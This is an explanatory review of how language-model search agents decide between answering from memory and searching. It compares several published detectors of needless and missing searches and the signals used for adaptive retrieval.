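# Over-searching and under-searching in language-model search agents

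## How a search agent chooses between memory and search

A search agent is a language model that can send queries to a search engine, read the results, and decide at each step whether to search again or answer. It is designed to search because what a model learned in training has gaps and goes out of date, and its wrong answers can look exactly like its right ones. Earlier systems used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looked up documents once for every question, before the model wrote anything. A search agent decides for itself whether to search, often several times per question, so it can search when it doesn't need to, which researchers call over-search, or fail to search when it should, which they call under-search.

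*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a training recipe that many later studies build on, includes a transcript in which an agent makes an unnecessary search. The agent had to find the city and state where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. It searched for the perfume and found Britney Spears, then searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. Although it now had the answer, it ran a third search for the location of McComb, Mississippi, before responding.

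A harder question asks which award the expansion of the magazine article "Is Google Making Us Stoopid?" was a finalist for. The agent searched for this three times in nearly the same words. The passages it retrieved were about the article, and the printed portions mention no award. It answered "National Magazine Award", but the correct answer was the Pulitzer Prize. The agent never searched for the expansion itself, though it could have searched again, since other transcripts from the same model include as many as four searches.

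The third perfume search is an example of over-search, which means searching when the agent could already have answered correctly from memory or from evidence it had retrieved. The award answer is an example of under-search, which means answering, or asserting a fact along the way, without a search that the agent needed to be correct.

*Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines over-search and under-search for individual steps of an agent's work, each of which produces a sub-answer. A search step is over-search if the model could have derived its sub-answer from its internal knowledge and the earlier steps alone. A step without a search is under-search if its sub-answer is wrong. *To Search or Not to Search* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) considers only the choice between searching and giving the final answer. It defines a search boundary as the point at which what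 the model remembers and has retrieved becomes enough to answer. Searching past that point is over-search, and answering before it is under-search.

Both versions can mistake a reasoning error for a missing search. If an agent has two correct birth dates but names the wrong person as the elder, no search would fix the error, yet a rule that equates wrong answers with missing searches will count this as a missing search. Establishing what an agent could have answered is a separate problem, and the detectors differ in how they do it.

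### The agent loop

Search-R1 prompts the model to reason first whenever it gets new information. If the model finds that it lacks some knowledge, it can write a query between search tags, and it can do this any number of times. If it needs nothing further, it writes its answer between answer tags.

The model then writes until it closes one of those tags or stops, and a small program reads the output. If the program finds a query, it sends it to the search engine, adds the top three passages to the transcript, and returns the transcript to the model, which reasons again. If it finds an answer, the loop ends. If it finds neither, it inserts a line telling the model to rethink. The loop also ends when the model reaches its limit on actions, which Jin and colleagues set at four, though some printed transcripts contain four searches and then an answer.

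No part of this program checks whether a search was necessary. The model decides whether to search by choosing which tag to open next, and it makes that choice the way it produces the rest of its text, by predicting what comes next. The reasoning it writes beforehand can inform the choice. In the perfume case, the agent wrote before the third search that it still needed to find out which city and state McComb, Mississippi was, although the name already gives both.

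In both studies, the agents search a saved copy of Wikipedia, not the live web. Jin and colleagues use a 2018 copy and a retriever called E5, which ranks passages by how close they are in meaning to the query. Zhang and colleagues use a copy from September 2025, cut into sentence-length pieces. Two studies can therefore test the same kind of agent on the same questions but give it different evidence, so a search that fails in one might succeed in the other.

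### Memory, retrieval and hops

Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall without looking anything up. It is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *ReSearch* (2025) describes it as internal knowledge acquired during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. Retrieval means fetching passages from outside the model. The perfume question shows why retrieval can help. When Jin and colleagues gave it to a comparison model with no search engine, the model wrote that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

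That question is also a multi-hop question, meaning it requires several linked facts, often from different documents. Researchers call it a bridge question because the agent must identify the singer before it can look up the singer's birthplace. A comparison question, such as "Who is older, Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II?", requires separate facts that the agent can look up in either order.

An agent can stop halfway through a multi-hop question. *MetaRAG* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to give a guitarist's nationality. It found his name, Vivian Campbell, but no passage with his nationality. Instead of completing the second hop, it made a plausible guess and answered with the band's nationality. This error is harder to spot than a failure to search at all, because the transcript contains a sensible query and relevant passages.

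Agents like these learn by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question, a program scores the complete attempt, called a rollout, and training makes the choices in high-scoring rollouts more likely. Search-R1 uses an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. The score is 1 if that answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not, so a correct rollout with four searches gets the same score as a correct rollout with none.

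### The question sets and how researchers score them

Seven question sets recur throughout this research. The scores in the table come from Jin and colleagues, who tested Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, in March 2025. "Memory" means the model answered directly, "one lookup" means a single retrieval for every question, and "agent" is the version they trained with Search-R1, starting from the base model. Each score is the share of questions answered correctly, judged by exact match.

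| Question set | What it contains | Memory | One lookup | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Natural Questions) | Questions that people typed into Google; mostly one hop | 0.134 | 0.349 | 0.480 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions of the quiz-night kind | 0.408 | 0.585 | 0.638 |
| PopQA | Short questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure | 0.140 | 0.392 | 0.457 |
| HotpotQA | Bridge and comparison questions that draw on several Wikipedia passages | 0.183 | 0.299 | 0.433 |
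| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Multi-hop questions over Wikipedia, built largely from templates | 0.250 | 0.235 | 0.382 |
| MuSiQue | Multi-hop questions composed by chaining single-hop ones | 0.031 | 0.058 | 0.196 |
| Bamboogle | A small set of hand-written two-hop questions | 0.120 | 0.208 | 0.432 |

An over-search rate measured on one question set can't be carried over to another, because the rate depends on how many of the questions the model can answer from memory. By the scores in the memory column, the model can answer about four in ten TriviaQA questions this way, so an agent that searches on every question will search needlessly fairly often. On MuSiQue the model can answer only about three in a hundred, so the same agent's first search would almost never be needless.

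Retrieval does not always improve results. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the model did slightly worse with a single lookup than from memory alone, and with the larger Qwen2.5-14B the drop was much bigger, from 0.253 to 0.160.

Exact match gives credit only when the model's final answer is the same string as the reference answer. It is easy to compute and leaves little room for dispute, but it can reject answers that seem correct. For example, when asked for the title of Weezer's debut album, the Search-R1 agent answered "Weezer". The passage it had retrieved said that the album was self-titled and was often called "The Blue Album". Because the reference answer was "The Blue Album", the agent scored zero, and Jin and colleagues list the case as a failure.

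Cover exact match, which Wu and colleagues use for part of their analysis, is looser. It gives credit if the reference answer appears anywhere in the model's answer, so a full sentence that contains "McComb, Mississippi" would pass. "Weezer" would still fail, and an answer that listed several candidates could pass without committing to any of them. These scoring problems also affect the count of search errors, because researchers who mark a good answer wrong may conclude that the agent should have searched more.

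### When a search is worth its cost

Suppose an agent can either answer now or search first. Let p0 be its chance of being right without the search and p1 its chance of being right with it. A right answer has a value of 1. A wrong answer has a value of −L, where L is its harm relative to the benefit of a right answer. Searching subtracts c, in the same units, to account for money and delay.

Answering now has an expected payoff of p0 − (1 − p0)L, which rearranges to p0(1 + L) − L. Searching first has an expected payoff of p1(1 + L) − L − c. Subtract the first from the second, and searching pays when

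(p1 − p0)(1 + L) > c.

Suppose the model can probably answer a question from memory, with p0 = 0.90, p1 = 0.95 and c = 0.08. If a wrong answer does no more harm than no answer (L = 0), the expected gain from searching is 0.05, which is less than c, so the agent should answer from memory. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good (L = 1), the gain doubles to 0.10, and the agent should search. Searching is worthwhile once L exceeds 0.6. Whether to check an answer that the model probably knows therefore depends partly on who is asking and what they will do with the answer.

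This simple derivation uses utility terms similar to those of Zhang and colleagues, who assign a reward to a correct answer, penalties to an incorrect answer and to searching, and a value to missing information. They treat the agent's knowledge as either sufficient or insufficient, with no probabilities, which gives the two extreme cases of the inequality. If p0 = 1, no search can raise the chance of being right, so every search is a waste. If p0 = 0, searching is worthwhile as long as p1(1 + L) exceeds c, which they assume. The difficult decisions are those where p0 is between 0 and 1.

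The left-hand side depends on the difference between p1 and p0, so a low chance of being right from memory is not by itself a reason to search. If the collection doesn't contain the answer, p1 is also low and searching doesn't help. Some agents can also decline to answer, which is called abstention. If abstaining scores 0, it is better than answering from memory whenever p0 is below L/(1 + L), which is one half when L = 1.

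Searching can also make an answer worse. Qi and colleagues describe an agent whose first search returned the right answer, the actor Toby Kebbell. It kept searching, switched to Tom Hiddleston, and ended with a wrong answer that its evidence did not support. *NoteVQA* (2026) tested vision-language models on 252 real-life questions. Retrieval let Qwen3.5-397B-A17B correct 33 of its errors but introduced 28 new ones.

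The net gain there is five answers, or about 0.02 per question, which would not justify searching on every question at the costs in the example above, even with L = 1. But an agent that could identify the 33 questions and search only on those would gain about 0.13 per question across the whole set. Some of those flips are probably due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on two attempts. Still, most of the benefit seems to come from choosing which questions to search on, which an average over all questions doesn't show.

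For multi-hop questions, p1 has to mean the chance of being right if the agent searches now and then continues sensibly, and c has to include the searches that follow. Suppose a question takes two lookups, and the agent has a 0.10 chance of being right from memory. The first lookup alone leaves this chance unchanged, but both together raise it to 0.80. If c is 0.08 per search, an agent that looked only one step ahead would not search, because the first search gains nothing by itself, even though the two searches together gain 0.70 for a total c of 0.16. It would therefore give up on the very questions where searching helps most. Further searches do eventually add less, though. On HotpotQA, Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising with further rounds of search but by less each time, especially after the third.

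### What calibration means here

In forecasting, calibration means that events given a 90% chance happen about nine times in ten. For a search agent, the term applies to actions. A well-calibrated agent searches when the expected gain justifies the extra time and computation, and otherwise answers from memory. It may still search often if many of its questions call for it.

The number of searches alone is weak evidence of which agent better decides when to search. *SAAS* (2026) reports an agent built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that made 40.2% fewer searches than the strongest competing method while its accuracy rose from 43.6% to 45.8%. Qi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on the same model that was also more accurate than a competing agent, at 41.7% against 39.8% by exact match, but it searched more, at 1.60 times per question against 1.32.

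Zero is the wrong target for either the over-search rate or the under-search rate, because an agent that made every decision correctly would still show both kinds of error in the count. For the earlier question with p0 = 0.90 and L = 1, searching is the right decision, but nine times in ten the model would have been right without it. A study that counts a search as over-search whenever the model could already have answered will mark nine in ten of these searches as over-search. With L = 0, answering from memory is the right decision, but one answer in ten will be wrong. A study that treats every wrong answer as a missing search will mark these as under-search, even though searching every time would only have halved the errors.

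## How needless and missing searches are detected

A transcript records what a search agent did, but not what it would have answered if it had acted differently. To show that a search was needless, researchers have to find out what the agent would have answered without it. To show that a search was missing, they have to find out whether one more search would have corrected a wrong answer. Studies from 2025 and 2026 use five main detectors, which can give different results for the same search.

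### Testing one step at a time

In *Search Wisely*, Wu and colleagues use a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to split a finished transcript into steps. Every step contains reasoning, and search steps also contain a query and the retrieved passages.

For each search step, the researchers cut the transcript off just before the query and add a sentence stating that the answer will come from the agent's own knowledge. The same agent then continues without a search engine. QwQ-32B compares this answer with the one the agent reached after searching, and if the two match, the search counts as over-search. Because the agent keeps the passages from its earlier searches, this test can catch a search for something it had already found.

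For each non-search step, the researchers use a stronger model's answer to the sub-question as the reference, with GPT-4o as one possible model. If the agent's answer doesn't match, the step counts as under-search. The detector outputs the share of search steps that count as over-search and the share of non-search steps that count as under-search.

This test counts a search as over-search if the agent would have given the same answer from memory, even if that answer is wrong. If the agent would have answered correctly from memory but gives a wrong answer after searching, the search counts as needed because the two answers differ. The under-search test is also limited, because it does not check whether a search would have returned anything better.

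*HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later training method from largely the same group, dropped the over-search test for two reasons. First, the added sentence can clash with the reasoning before it. An agent about to search has often just written that it lacks a fact, and the added sentence then commits it to answering anyway. Wu and colleagues report that this can produce unnatural, low-quality answers. Such answers are less likely to match the searched one, so the old test probably missed some over-search. Second, the test takes extra compute, because testing a search late in a long transcript means processing all the earlier text again.

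To test whether a search was needed, the model receives only the search query, without the earlier transcript, and answers it from memory. GPT-4.1 mini then compares this answer with the conclusion the agent wrote at the end of the search step. If the two mean the same thing, the search counts as over-search. For non-search steps, GPT-5 mini reads the step's reasoning and conclusion and checks whether the facts are right and whether the conclusion follows. If either check fails, the step counts as under-search. GPT-5 mini has no passages or reference answer to check against, so it relies on its general knowledge.

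The agent has to write in a fixed format that marks each step and ends it with a conclusion, so that the steps are easy to separate. In the older Search-R1 format, one block of reasoning often mixed the result of the last search with the plan for the next one, and claims from memory were unmarked. With the new format, a simple program can split the steps, which QwQ-32B did before. In one profiled run, the extra answers and judge calls took about 42 of the 325 seconds in each training step, so the detector is fast enough to run during training.

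Wu and colleagues define the two rates as follows:

over-search rate = Σ O(T) / Σ S(T)

under-search rate = Σ U(T) / Σ N(T)

Here T is the transcript for one question. S(T) is the number of search steps in T, and O(T) is how many of those the detector marks as over-search. N(T) is the number of non-search steps, and U(T) is how many of those it marks as under-search. The sums run over all the test questions, so a question with four searches counts four times as much toward the over-search rate as a question with one.

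The standalone query avoids the problem of the clashing sentence, but it leaves out the evidence that the agent has already retrieved. If an agent finds an obscure fact and then searches for it again, the second search counts as needed because the model still can't answer the query from memory. Over-search includes searching for what the model remembers and searching for what the agent has already found, but the test covers only the first kind. It may also miss some of those searches, because a conclusion that summarises a passage can contain details that a short answer from memory lacks, and a strict judge could then decide that the two differ.

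The test also doesn't consider whether the query was relevant to the question. Wu and colleagues describe a question that asked for the birthplace of the performer of "Slow Down (Lacy J. Dalton Song)". The agent overlooked the name in the brackets, found three artists with a song called "Slow Down", and looked up the birthplace of each. The detector marked the last of these searches, for Selena Gomez's birthplace, as needless because the model already knew it. The search was a waste, but only because the agent was researching the wrong singer. If that singer had been too obscure for the model to know her birthplace, the test would have counted the search as needed.

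### Testing the whole question

Zhang and colleagues' method, DAS (Decision Boundary Alignment for Deep Search agents), tests whether the agent could already have answered the original question, not just the current sub-question. It goes back to each point where the agent chose to search. The agent keeps what it had retrieved by then, but receives a prompt stating that it has all the information it needs and must answer directly. If this forced answer is correct, the search counts as over-search.

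This test compares the answer with the dataset's reference answer, so two matching wrong answers don't count as over-search. It also catches repeated searches, because the agent still has the evidence from its earlier ones. However, it works only on questions with a known answer. Zhang and colleagues describe the procedure as a causal intervention, which means changing one decision and observing what follows. But they also change the prompt, and the new prompt can be false. An agent that would normally say it didn't know may guess when told that it has everything it needs.

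Zhang and colleagues identify under-search from the final answer alone. If the answer is wrong, they infer that the agent had insufficient information. This rule also counts cases where the agent misread a good passage, searched repeatedly in a collection that lacked the answer, or gave a good answer that failed exact match. Their pipeline makes the agent search again after a wrong answer to create training examples, but the error counts as under-search whether or not the extra search helps.

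The resulting under-search rate is close to the plain error rate. For HotpotQA questions that need five or more supporting facts, Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.300 and an under-search rate of 0.700, so the under-search rate equals the error rate. For their 7B agent trained by reinforcement learning, the error rate on HotpotQA is 0.593 by exact match and the under-search rate is 0.543. Making the agent better at reading passages would lower the under-search rate even if the agent searched as before.

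*SAAS* replaces the single forced answer with repeated attempts. During training, the current model tries each question several times with search disabled and several times with search enabled. Let n_d be the number of correct attempts without search and n_e the number of correct attempts with it. The sorting rule is:

- No search: n_d is at least δ, a threshold set to 2.
- Needs search: n_d is 0 and n_e is at least 1.
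- Undetermined: anything else.

On a no-search question, every search counts as unnecessary. On a question that needs search, N_min is the fewest searches in any correct attempt, and an attempt with N searches has max(0, N − N_min) redundant ones. On undetermined questions, searches don't count against the agent.

N_min is more flexible than the simpler check in Wu and colleagues' *Search Wisely*, which compares the number of searches with the number of hops the dataset's creators assigned to the question. Unlike a fixed hop count, N_min can account for a model that remembers one of two facts and so needs only one search. But N_min gives only the number of excess searches, without identifying which ones they were. The method also has no category for under-search. An agent that answers a needs-search question from memory and gets it wrong gets no credit for the answer.

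The labels in *SAAS* apply only to one model at one point in its training. The share of questions the model could answer without search rose from 12.7% at training step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. A search that counts as needed early in training can therefore count as needless later, even for the same question and query.

### Asking the model whether it can answer

Qi and colleagues avoid generating an alternative answer at all. In their method, MetaRAG, the model reads the question and everything retrieved so far, along with an instruction to reply only "Yes" or "No" to whether it can answer confidently. The researchers don't wait for the reply. They take the scores that the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next word, convert them into two probabilities that add up to one, and compute a belief score:

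b = P(Yes) − P(No)

The score b measures the model's confidence that it can answer, from −1 (certain that it can't) to 1 (certain that it can). Qi and colleagues compare b with what the agent did, using a margin m. A step is over-search if the agent searched when b was above m, and under-search if it answered when b was below −m. Scores between −m and m are inconclusive. In the main experiments m is 0, so almost no score is inconclusive, and a "Yes" probability of 0.51 is enough to classify the model as confident that it can answer.

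This detector needs the least compute of the five, since it takes one extra pass through the model and no judge or reference answer. It is also the only one that relies entirely on information available when the agent made its choice. Its weakness is that it measures whether the agent acted in line with its belief, which can be wrong. It doesn't flag an overconfident model that answers wrongly from memory, but it marks the search as needless if the same model cautiously decides to search. Qi and colleagues limit this problem in training by giving no reward for consistency when the final answer is wrong, but this doesn't change the detector's labels.

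### One question, five verdicts

The perfume question, which asks for the birthplace of the singer behind Curious, shows how much the detectors' results can differ. Suppose a model correctly remembers that the singer is Britney Spears but wrongly remembers her birthplace as Kentwood, Louisiana, where she grew up. The agent makes three searches: one for the singer behind Curious, one for Spears's birthplace, and one that rewords the birthplace search. It then gives the right answer, McComb, Mississippi.

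Suppose also that the model's probability of "Yes" is 0.30 before the first search, 0.80 before the second and 0.95 before the third, which gives belief scores of −0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. In the table, the "memory with context" test comes from *Search Wisely*, "standalone query" from *HiPRAG*, "forced answer" from DAS, "repeated attempts" from *SAAS*, and "belief score" from MetaRAG.

| Detector | Singer search | Birthplace search | Repeated search | Share marked as over-search |
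|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory with context | Over-search | Needed | Over-search | 2 of 3 |
| Standalone query | Over-search | Needed | Needed | 1 of 3 |
| Forced answer | Needed | Needed | Over-search | 1 of 3 |
| Repeated attempts | Not identified | Not identified | Not identified | 2 of 3 |
| Belief score | Needed | Over-search | Over-search | 2 of 3 |

Both step-level tests count the singer search as needless because the model already knew the singer. The forced-answer test counts it as needed because the model would still have given the wrong final answer, Kentwood. Only the standalone-query test, which ignores the passage that names McComb, counts the repeated search as needed. The one search that corrected the model's mistake counts as needless under the belief score because the model was confident in its wrong answer.

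Suppose the model answers Kentwood in every repeated attempt without search, but in one attempt with search it recalls Spears and looks up only her birthplace. The question then requires search, N_min is 1, and two of the three searches are redundant.

The standalone-query and forced-answer tests each flag one search in three, but they flag different searches. A study that reported only the rate would make the two tests appear to agree.

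Now suppose the agent doesn't search at all. It names Spears in one step, gives Kentwood as her birthplace in the next, and answers Kentwood. Both step-level tests mark the birthplace step, so the under-search rate for this transcript is one half. DAS marks the final answer, the only one in the transcript. *SAAS* has no label for the error. If the belief score is still 0.6, MetaRAG treats the answer as consistent and finds no under-search.

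In another variation, the agent searches for Spears's birthplace and retrieves a passage that mentions both towns, but misreads it and answers Kentwood. The model also answers Kentwood from memory, which matches the conclusion of the search step, so both step-level tests mark the search as needless. DAS, however, marks the final answer as under-search because it is wrong. Neither label identifies the agent's actual mistake, which was misreading the passage.

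### Lucky guesses, useful checks and reasoning errors

A correct forced answer doesn't prove that the agent knew the answer. For a comparison question with two options, such as which of two people is older, a pure guess is right half the time. Testing with a single forced answer would therefore count half of these searches as over-search even if the model knew nothing. Zhang and colleagues report an over-search rate of 0.738 on HotpotQA's comparison questions and 0.319 on its bridge questions. Guessing would produce such a gap, but comparison questions may also be easier to answer from memory.

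Repeating the attempt doesn't necessarily filter out lucky guesses. If a model without search guesses five times on a two-option question, its chance of getting at least two right is 26 in 32, or about 81%, so a threshold of two would usually put the question in the no-search group. For an open question on which a guess is right one time in ten, the chance is about 8%, slightly below the 10% from a single forced answer. Requiring four right answers out of five would lower the chance for two-option questions to about 19%.

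A stricter threshold may produce a worse training signal. *SAAS* tested thresholds from 1 to 4 with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the trained agent was most accurate at 2 (45.8%, compared with 43.7% at 3 and 43.0% at 4). This supports using 2 in training, but it doesn't show that 2 sorts the questions correctly, because *SAAS* judged each threshold by the accuracy of the resulting agent.

The minimum search count is even more sensitive to luck, because one lucky attempt sets it for all the others. Suppose a question needs two searches, but five attempts each stop after one and guess, with a one in ten chance of being right. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 41%. If one does, N_min falls to 1, and an attempt that made both necessary searches is counted as having made a redundant one. Adding more attempts makes this worse, because they can lower the minimum but never raise it.

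The tests that generate an alternative answer use hindsight, so they count even a sensible check of a right answer as needless. The belief score doesn't use hindsight, but its cut-off can be wrong. In the earlier example, searching raises the chance of a right answer to 0.95, a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth −1, and each search subtracts 0.08. Searching is then worthwhile whenever the chance of being right from memory is below 0.91. If P(Yes) were an accurate estimate of that chance, the cut-off for b would be 0.82. With a cut-off of 0, MetaRAG would mark a search at P(Yes) = 0.70 as needless, even though the expected payoff is 0.82 for searching and 0.40 for answering at once.

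To detect under-search, the *HiPRAG* judge checks whether a step's conclusion follows from its reasoning, so a logical error counts as under-search even if every fact in the step is correct. Wu and colleagues chose not to mark correct but incomplete steps as under-search, because completeness depends on the agent's whole plan and penalising these steps would push the agent to search too much. As a result, an agent can stop before finding the last fact it needs, without any of its steps counting as under-search.

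A fairer test would make the agent search at the point of the error and count the error as under-searching only if the new evidence corrects the answer. Researchers would need to repeat the test several times because the answer might change by chance. A judge could also exclude cases in which the agent had already retrieved a passage containing the answer but failed to extract it.

### When the judge is wrong

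Four of the detectors depend on a judgment of whether answers are correct or equivalent, and two of them use another language model to make that judgment at every step. Wu and colleagues checked the *HiPRAG* judges by hand on 200 transcripts and found that they were right on 98.3% of the over-search decisions and 95.6% of the under-search decisions.

Over-search is rare by this detector, so a judge could be almost as accurate by never marking a search as needless. For example, the paper reports a measured over-search rate of 4.9% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training. Out of 1,000 search steps, the judge would mark 49 as needless and misjudge about 17 of the 1,000. If all 17 errors were false alarms, a third of the marked searches would be needed. If all 17 were misses, there would be 66 needless searches, not 49. The accuracy figure alone doesn't show which of these is closer. The problem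 is smaller for under-search, because the same agent's rate is 38.1% and the judge is wrong about only 44 steps in 1,000.

When Wu and colleagues replaced the OpenAI judges with much smaller Qwen3-4B models, the agent's over-search rate stayed at 4.9%, but its under-search rate rose from 38.1% to 42.4%. They suggest that the weaker judge overlooked some false claims during training, so the agent learned to stop searching too early. The comparison doesn't isolate measurement error, because changing the judge also changed the agent. The result is still consistent with the difference between the judging tasks, since deciding whether two short answers match (for over-search) is easier than deciding whether a claim is true (for under-search).

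The judges' knowledge can also be newer than the evidence. Both step-level detectors were developed with agents that search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, while the reference answers and fact checks come from models trained years later. If an agent names the 2018 holder of an office that has since changed hands, the judge may mark the step as under-search, even though searching the 2018 copy would only have confirmed the agent's answer.

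### Why the rates can't be compared across studies

*HiPRAG*'s best-known result, a fall in the over-search rate from over 27% to 2.3%, compares numbers from two different detectors. Wu and colleagues got 27.7% by applying the memory-with-context test to a Search-R1 agent on four multi-hop question sets. The 2.3% comes from the standalone-query test on seven sets, three of which consist mostly of single-hop questions. On the standalone-query test, the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model trained without the reward for good search decisions had a rate of 5.2%. The like-for-like fall is from 5.2% to 2.3%, and most of the apparent improvement comes from changing the measure.

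Even that smaller fall depends on how the results are averaged. The unweighted average of the rates Wu and colleagues report for the seven question sets is 4.5% without the reward and 2.7% with it.

*SAAS* measured a *HiPRAG* agent based on the same model with its own method and got very different numbers. It found that 19.5% of the agent's searches were redundant, and that the agent searched on 100% of the questions it could have answered from memory. The 100% is a share of questions, not of searches, so it doesn't strictly contradict the 2.3%, but the two are hard to reconcile. The untrained model answered 29.1% of the questions correctly from memory, and the trained agent made 2.19 searches per question. If the agent could still answer those questions from memory and searched at least once on each, at least about 13% of its searches were on questions that needed none. One would expect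 the standalone-query test to mark most of these as needless.

The denominators in DAS are less clear, because Zhang and colleagues give no formula for their two rates. The over-search and under-search rates add up to less than one in all their results. This is consistent with both being shares of questions, but rates over separate groups of steps could also add up to less than one. The reported figures also differ between the text and the table. For Qwen2.5-7B on NQ, over-search rises after reinforcement learning from 0.196 to 0.263 in the text but from 0.127 to 0.328 in the table, an increase three times as large.

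Even with the same detector and formula, an agent's rate can change without its decisions improving, because the denominator depends on the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent takes 20 non-search steps on 100 questions and 10 of those steps are wrong, so its under-search rate is 50%. If training leads it to add 100 non-search steps stating facts it knows well, the rate falls to 10 in 120, or about 8%, though the agent still makes the same 10 mistakes.

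The opposite problem arises when an agent searches at nearly every step and leaves few non-search steps to count. For Qwen2.5-3B trained without the step-level reward, Wu and colleagues report under-search rates of 33.3% on NQ, 66.7% on both TriviaQA and MuSiQue, and 0.0% on Bamboogle. A handful of steps would produce simple fractions like these, and if that is the reason, judging one or two steps differently could change a rate by tens of percentage points. Counting wrong claims from memory per 100 questions would avoid both problems. In the example with 100 extra facts, that count would be 10 both before and after training.

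## Signals that predict when retrieval will help

Most of the detectors above need a finished transcript, a trial answer or a reference answer. An agent that is about to search or answer has none of these, so it needs a signal available at that moment. Adaptive retrieval methods use such a signal to decide, for each question or step, whether to retrieve. Most of them compute a score and retrieve if it falls on the uncertain side of a threshold.

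Searching is worthwhile when (p1 − p0)(1 + L) > c, so the ideal signal would estimate p1 − p0, the amount by which a search raises the chance of a correct answer. Nearly all the signals below estimate only p0, the chance of answering correctly from memory, so they predict whether the model will be wrong without retrieval but not whether retrieval will help.

### Signals in the question

Work on predicting when retrieval will help predates search agents. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) examined a model that did a lookup for every token (a word or piece of a word) it predicted. The model searched a store of 103 million earlier contexts for similar ones and mixed the tokens that had followed them into its own prediction. The lookups made the model about fourteen times slower and worsened its prediction for 61% of tokens.

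He and colleagues therefore trained a small network, the retrieval adaptor, to choose which lookups to skip. Its inputs include frequency counts for the last few words, the model's internal representation of the text, the model's highest next-token probability, and the entropy of its prediction, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. The network gives each lookup a weight, and the system skips those with the lowest weights. Skipping half of them nearly doubled the speed and left the model's prediction error almost unchanged. A version trained to give a yes or no did no better than skipping lookups at random, which He and colleagues attribute partly to noisy training labels.

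Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, decided whether to retrieve once per question, using only the question. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on 16 kinds of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a film's director. They measured popularity by the monthly Wikipedia page views of the person, place or work in the question. Models recalled facts about well-known subjects much better than obscure ones, and larger models improved mainly on the well-known ones. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 20 billion parameters got 16% right, and GPT-3 davinci-003, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, got only 19%.

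Adding one retrieved passage per question changed davinci-003's answers from wrong to right on 17% of questions and from right to wrong on 10%. The model was right both with and without the passage on 24%, and wrong both times on 49%. The passage contained the correct answer for 42% of all questions, but for only 14% of those where adding it made a right answer wrong.

The popularity rule retrieves when the page views fall below a threshold, which Mallen and colleagues tuned separately for each kind of fact. With this rule, davinci-003 paired with BM25, a keyword-matching retriever, used retrieval on only 40% of questions. The best adaptive system reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above any system that treated all questions alike. That system also had the model write its own background passage before answering popular questions, so the gain can't all be credited to the popularity rule. A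 perfect choice between memory alone and one retrieved passage would have reached 51%, the sum of the 24%, 17% and 10%.

The rule did little for small models because there were few questions on which their memory was more reliable than retrieval. Applying it also requires knowing which entity a question is about and how many people read its page, information that PopQA includes but users' questions don't.

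Adaptive-RAG (Jeong et al., 2024) uses a small classifier to judge a question's complexity and choose between no retrieval, one retrieval and several rounds. Complexity is a poor guide to what a model remembers, because a simple question can be about an obscure person. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk et al., 2025) tested how well such signals predict a model's errors using AUROC, the chance that a signal ranks a question the model would get wrong as more uncertain than one it would get right. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. Adaptive-RAG scored 0.49 on TriviaQA but 0.71 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, perhaps because the number of hops is easier to recognise in questions built from templates.

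Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of question signals in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*. They computed 27 features without running the model at question time. These included page views, word frequencies, question type, and the number of facts a knowledge graph holds about each entity. On all six question sets, the best single group of features came within 1.4 points of the best uncertainty method in their comparison.

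That result is less impressive than it sounds, because both kinds of method made nearly the same choice for every question. On HotpotQA, for example, nearly all of them retrieved for about 90% or more of questions and were about as accurate as always retrieving. No single feature group beat the better of never retrieving and always retrieving by more than one point on any dataset. One group also isn't fully independent of the model, because it uses ratings, collected from the model in advance, of how much the model knows about each entity.

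### Signals in the model

FLARE, from 2023, uses token probabilities to decide when to retrieve. The model drafts its next sentence, and if any token falls below a probability threshold, the system turns the draft into a query, retrieves, and has the model write the sentence again. But a low probability may reflect uncertainty about wording rather than facts. For example, a model can assign high probability to the right birthplace but split probability between "born in" and "a native of". A false sentence can also contain no low-probability tokens. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that on 53% of all HotpotQA questions, FLARE's signal indicated that Llama 3.1 8B could answer correctly, but its answer was wrong.

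DRAGIN (2024) ignores common words such as "the". *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as combining token uncertainty with attention, the weights that determine how strongly a model draws on each earlier token. DRAGIN also uses attention to write better queries. It often answers well, but its signal is weak, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.58 on the six datasets in the 2025 comparison. It classed every question there as one the model couldn't answer, and it retrieved more than twice per question even on datasets where one lookup should be enough, so its accuracy probably comes more from frequent retrieval and good queries than from good timing.

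Another approach is to train the model to request retrieval. In *When to Retrieve*, Labruna, Campos and Azkune (2024) first tested Llama 2 7B on training questions without any passages. They then trained it to give the answers it had got right and to output a special retrieve token for the questions it had got wrong. For the latter, they also trained it separately to answer from a supplied passage. They called the resulting model Adapt-LLM and tested it on PopQA.

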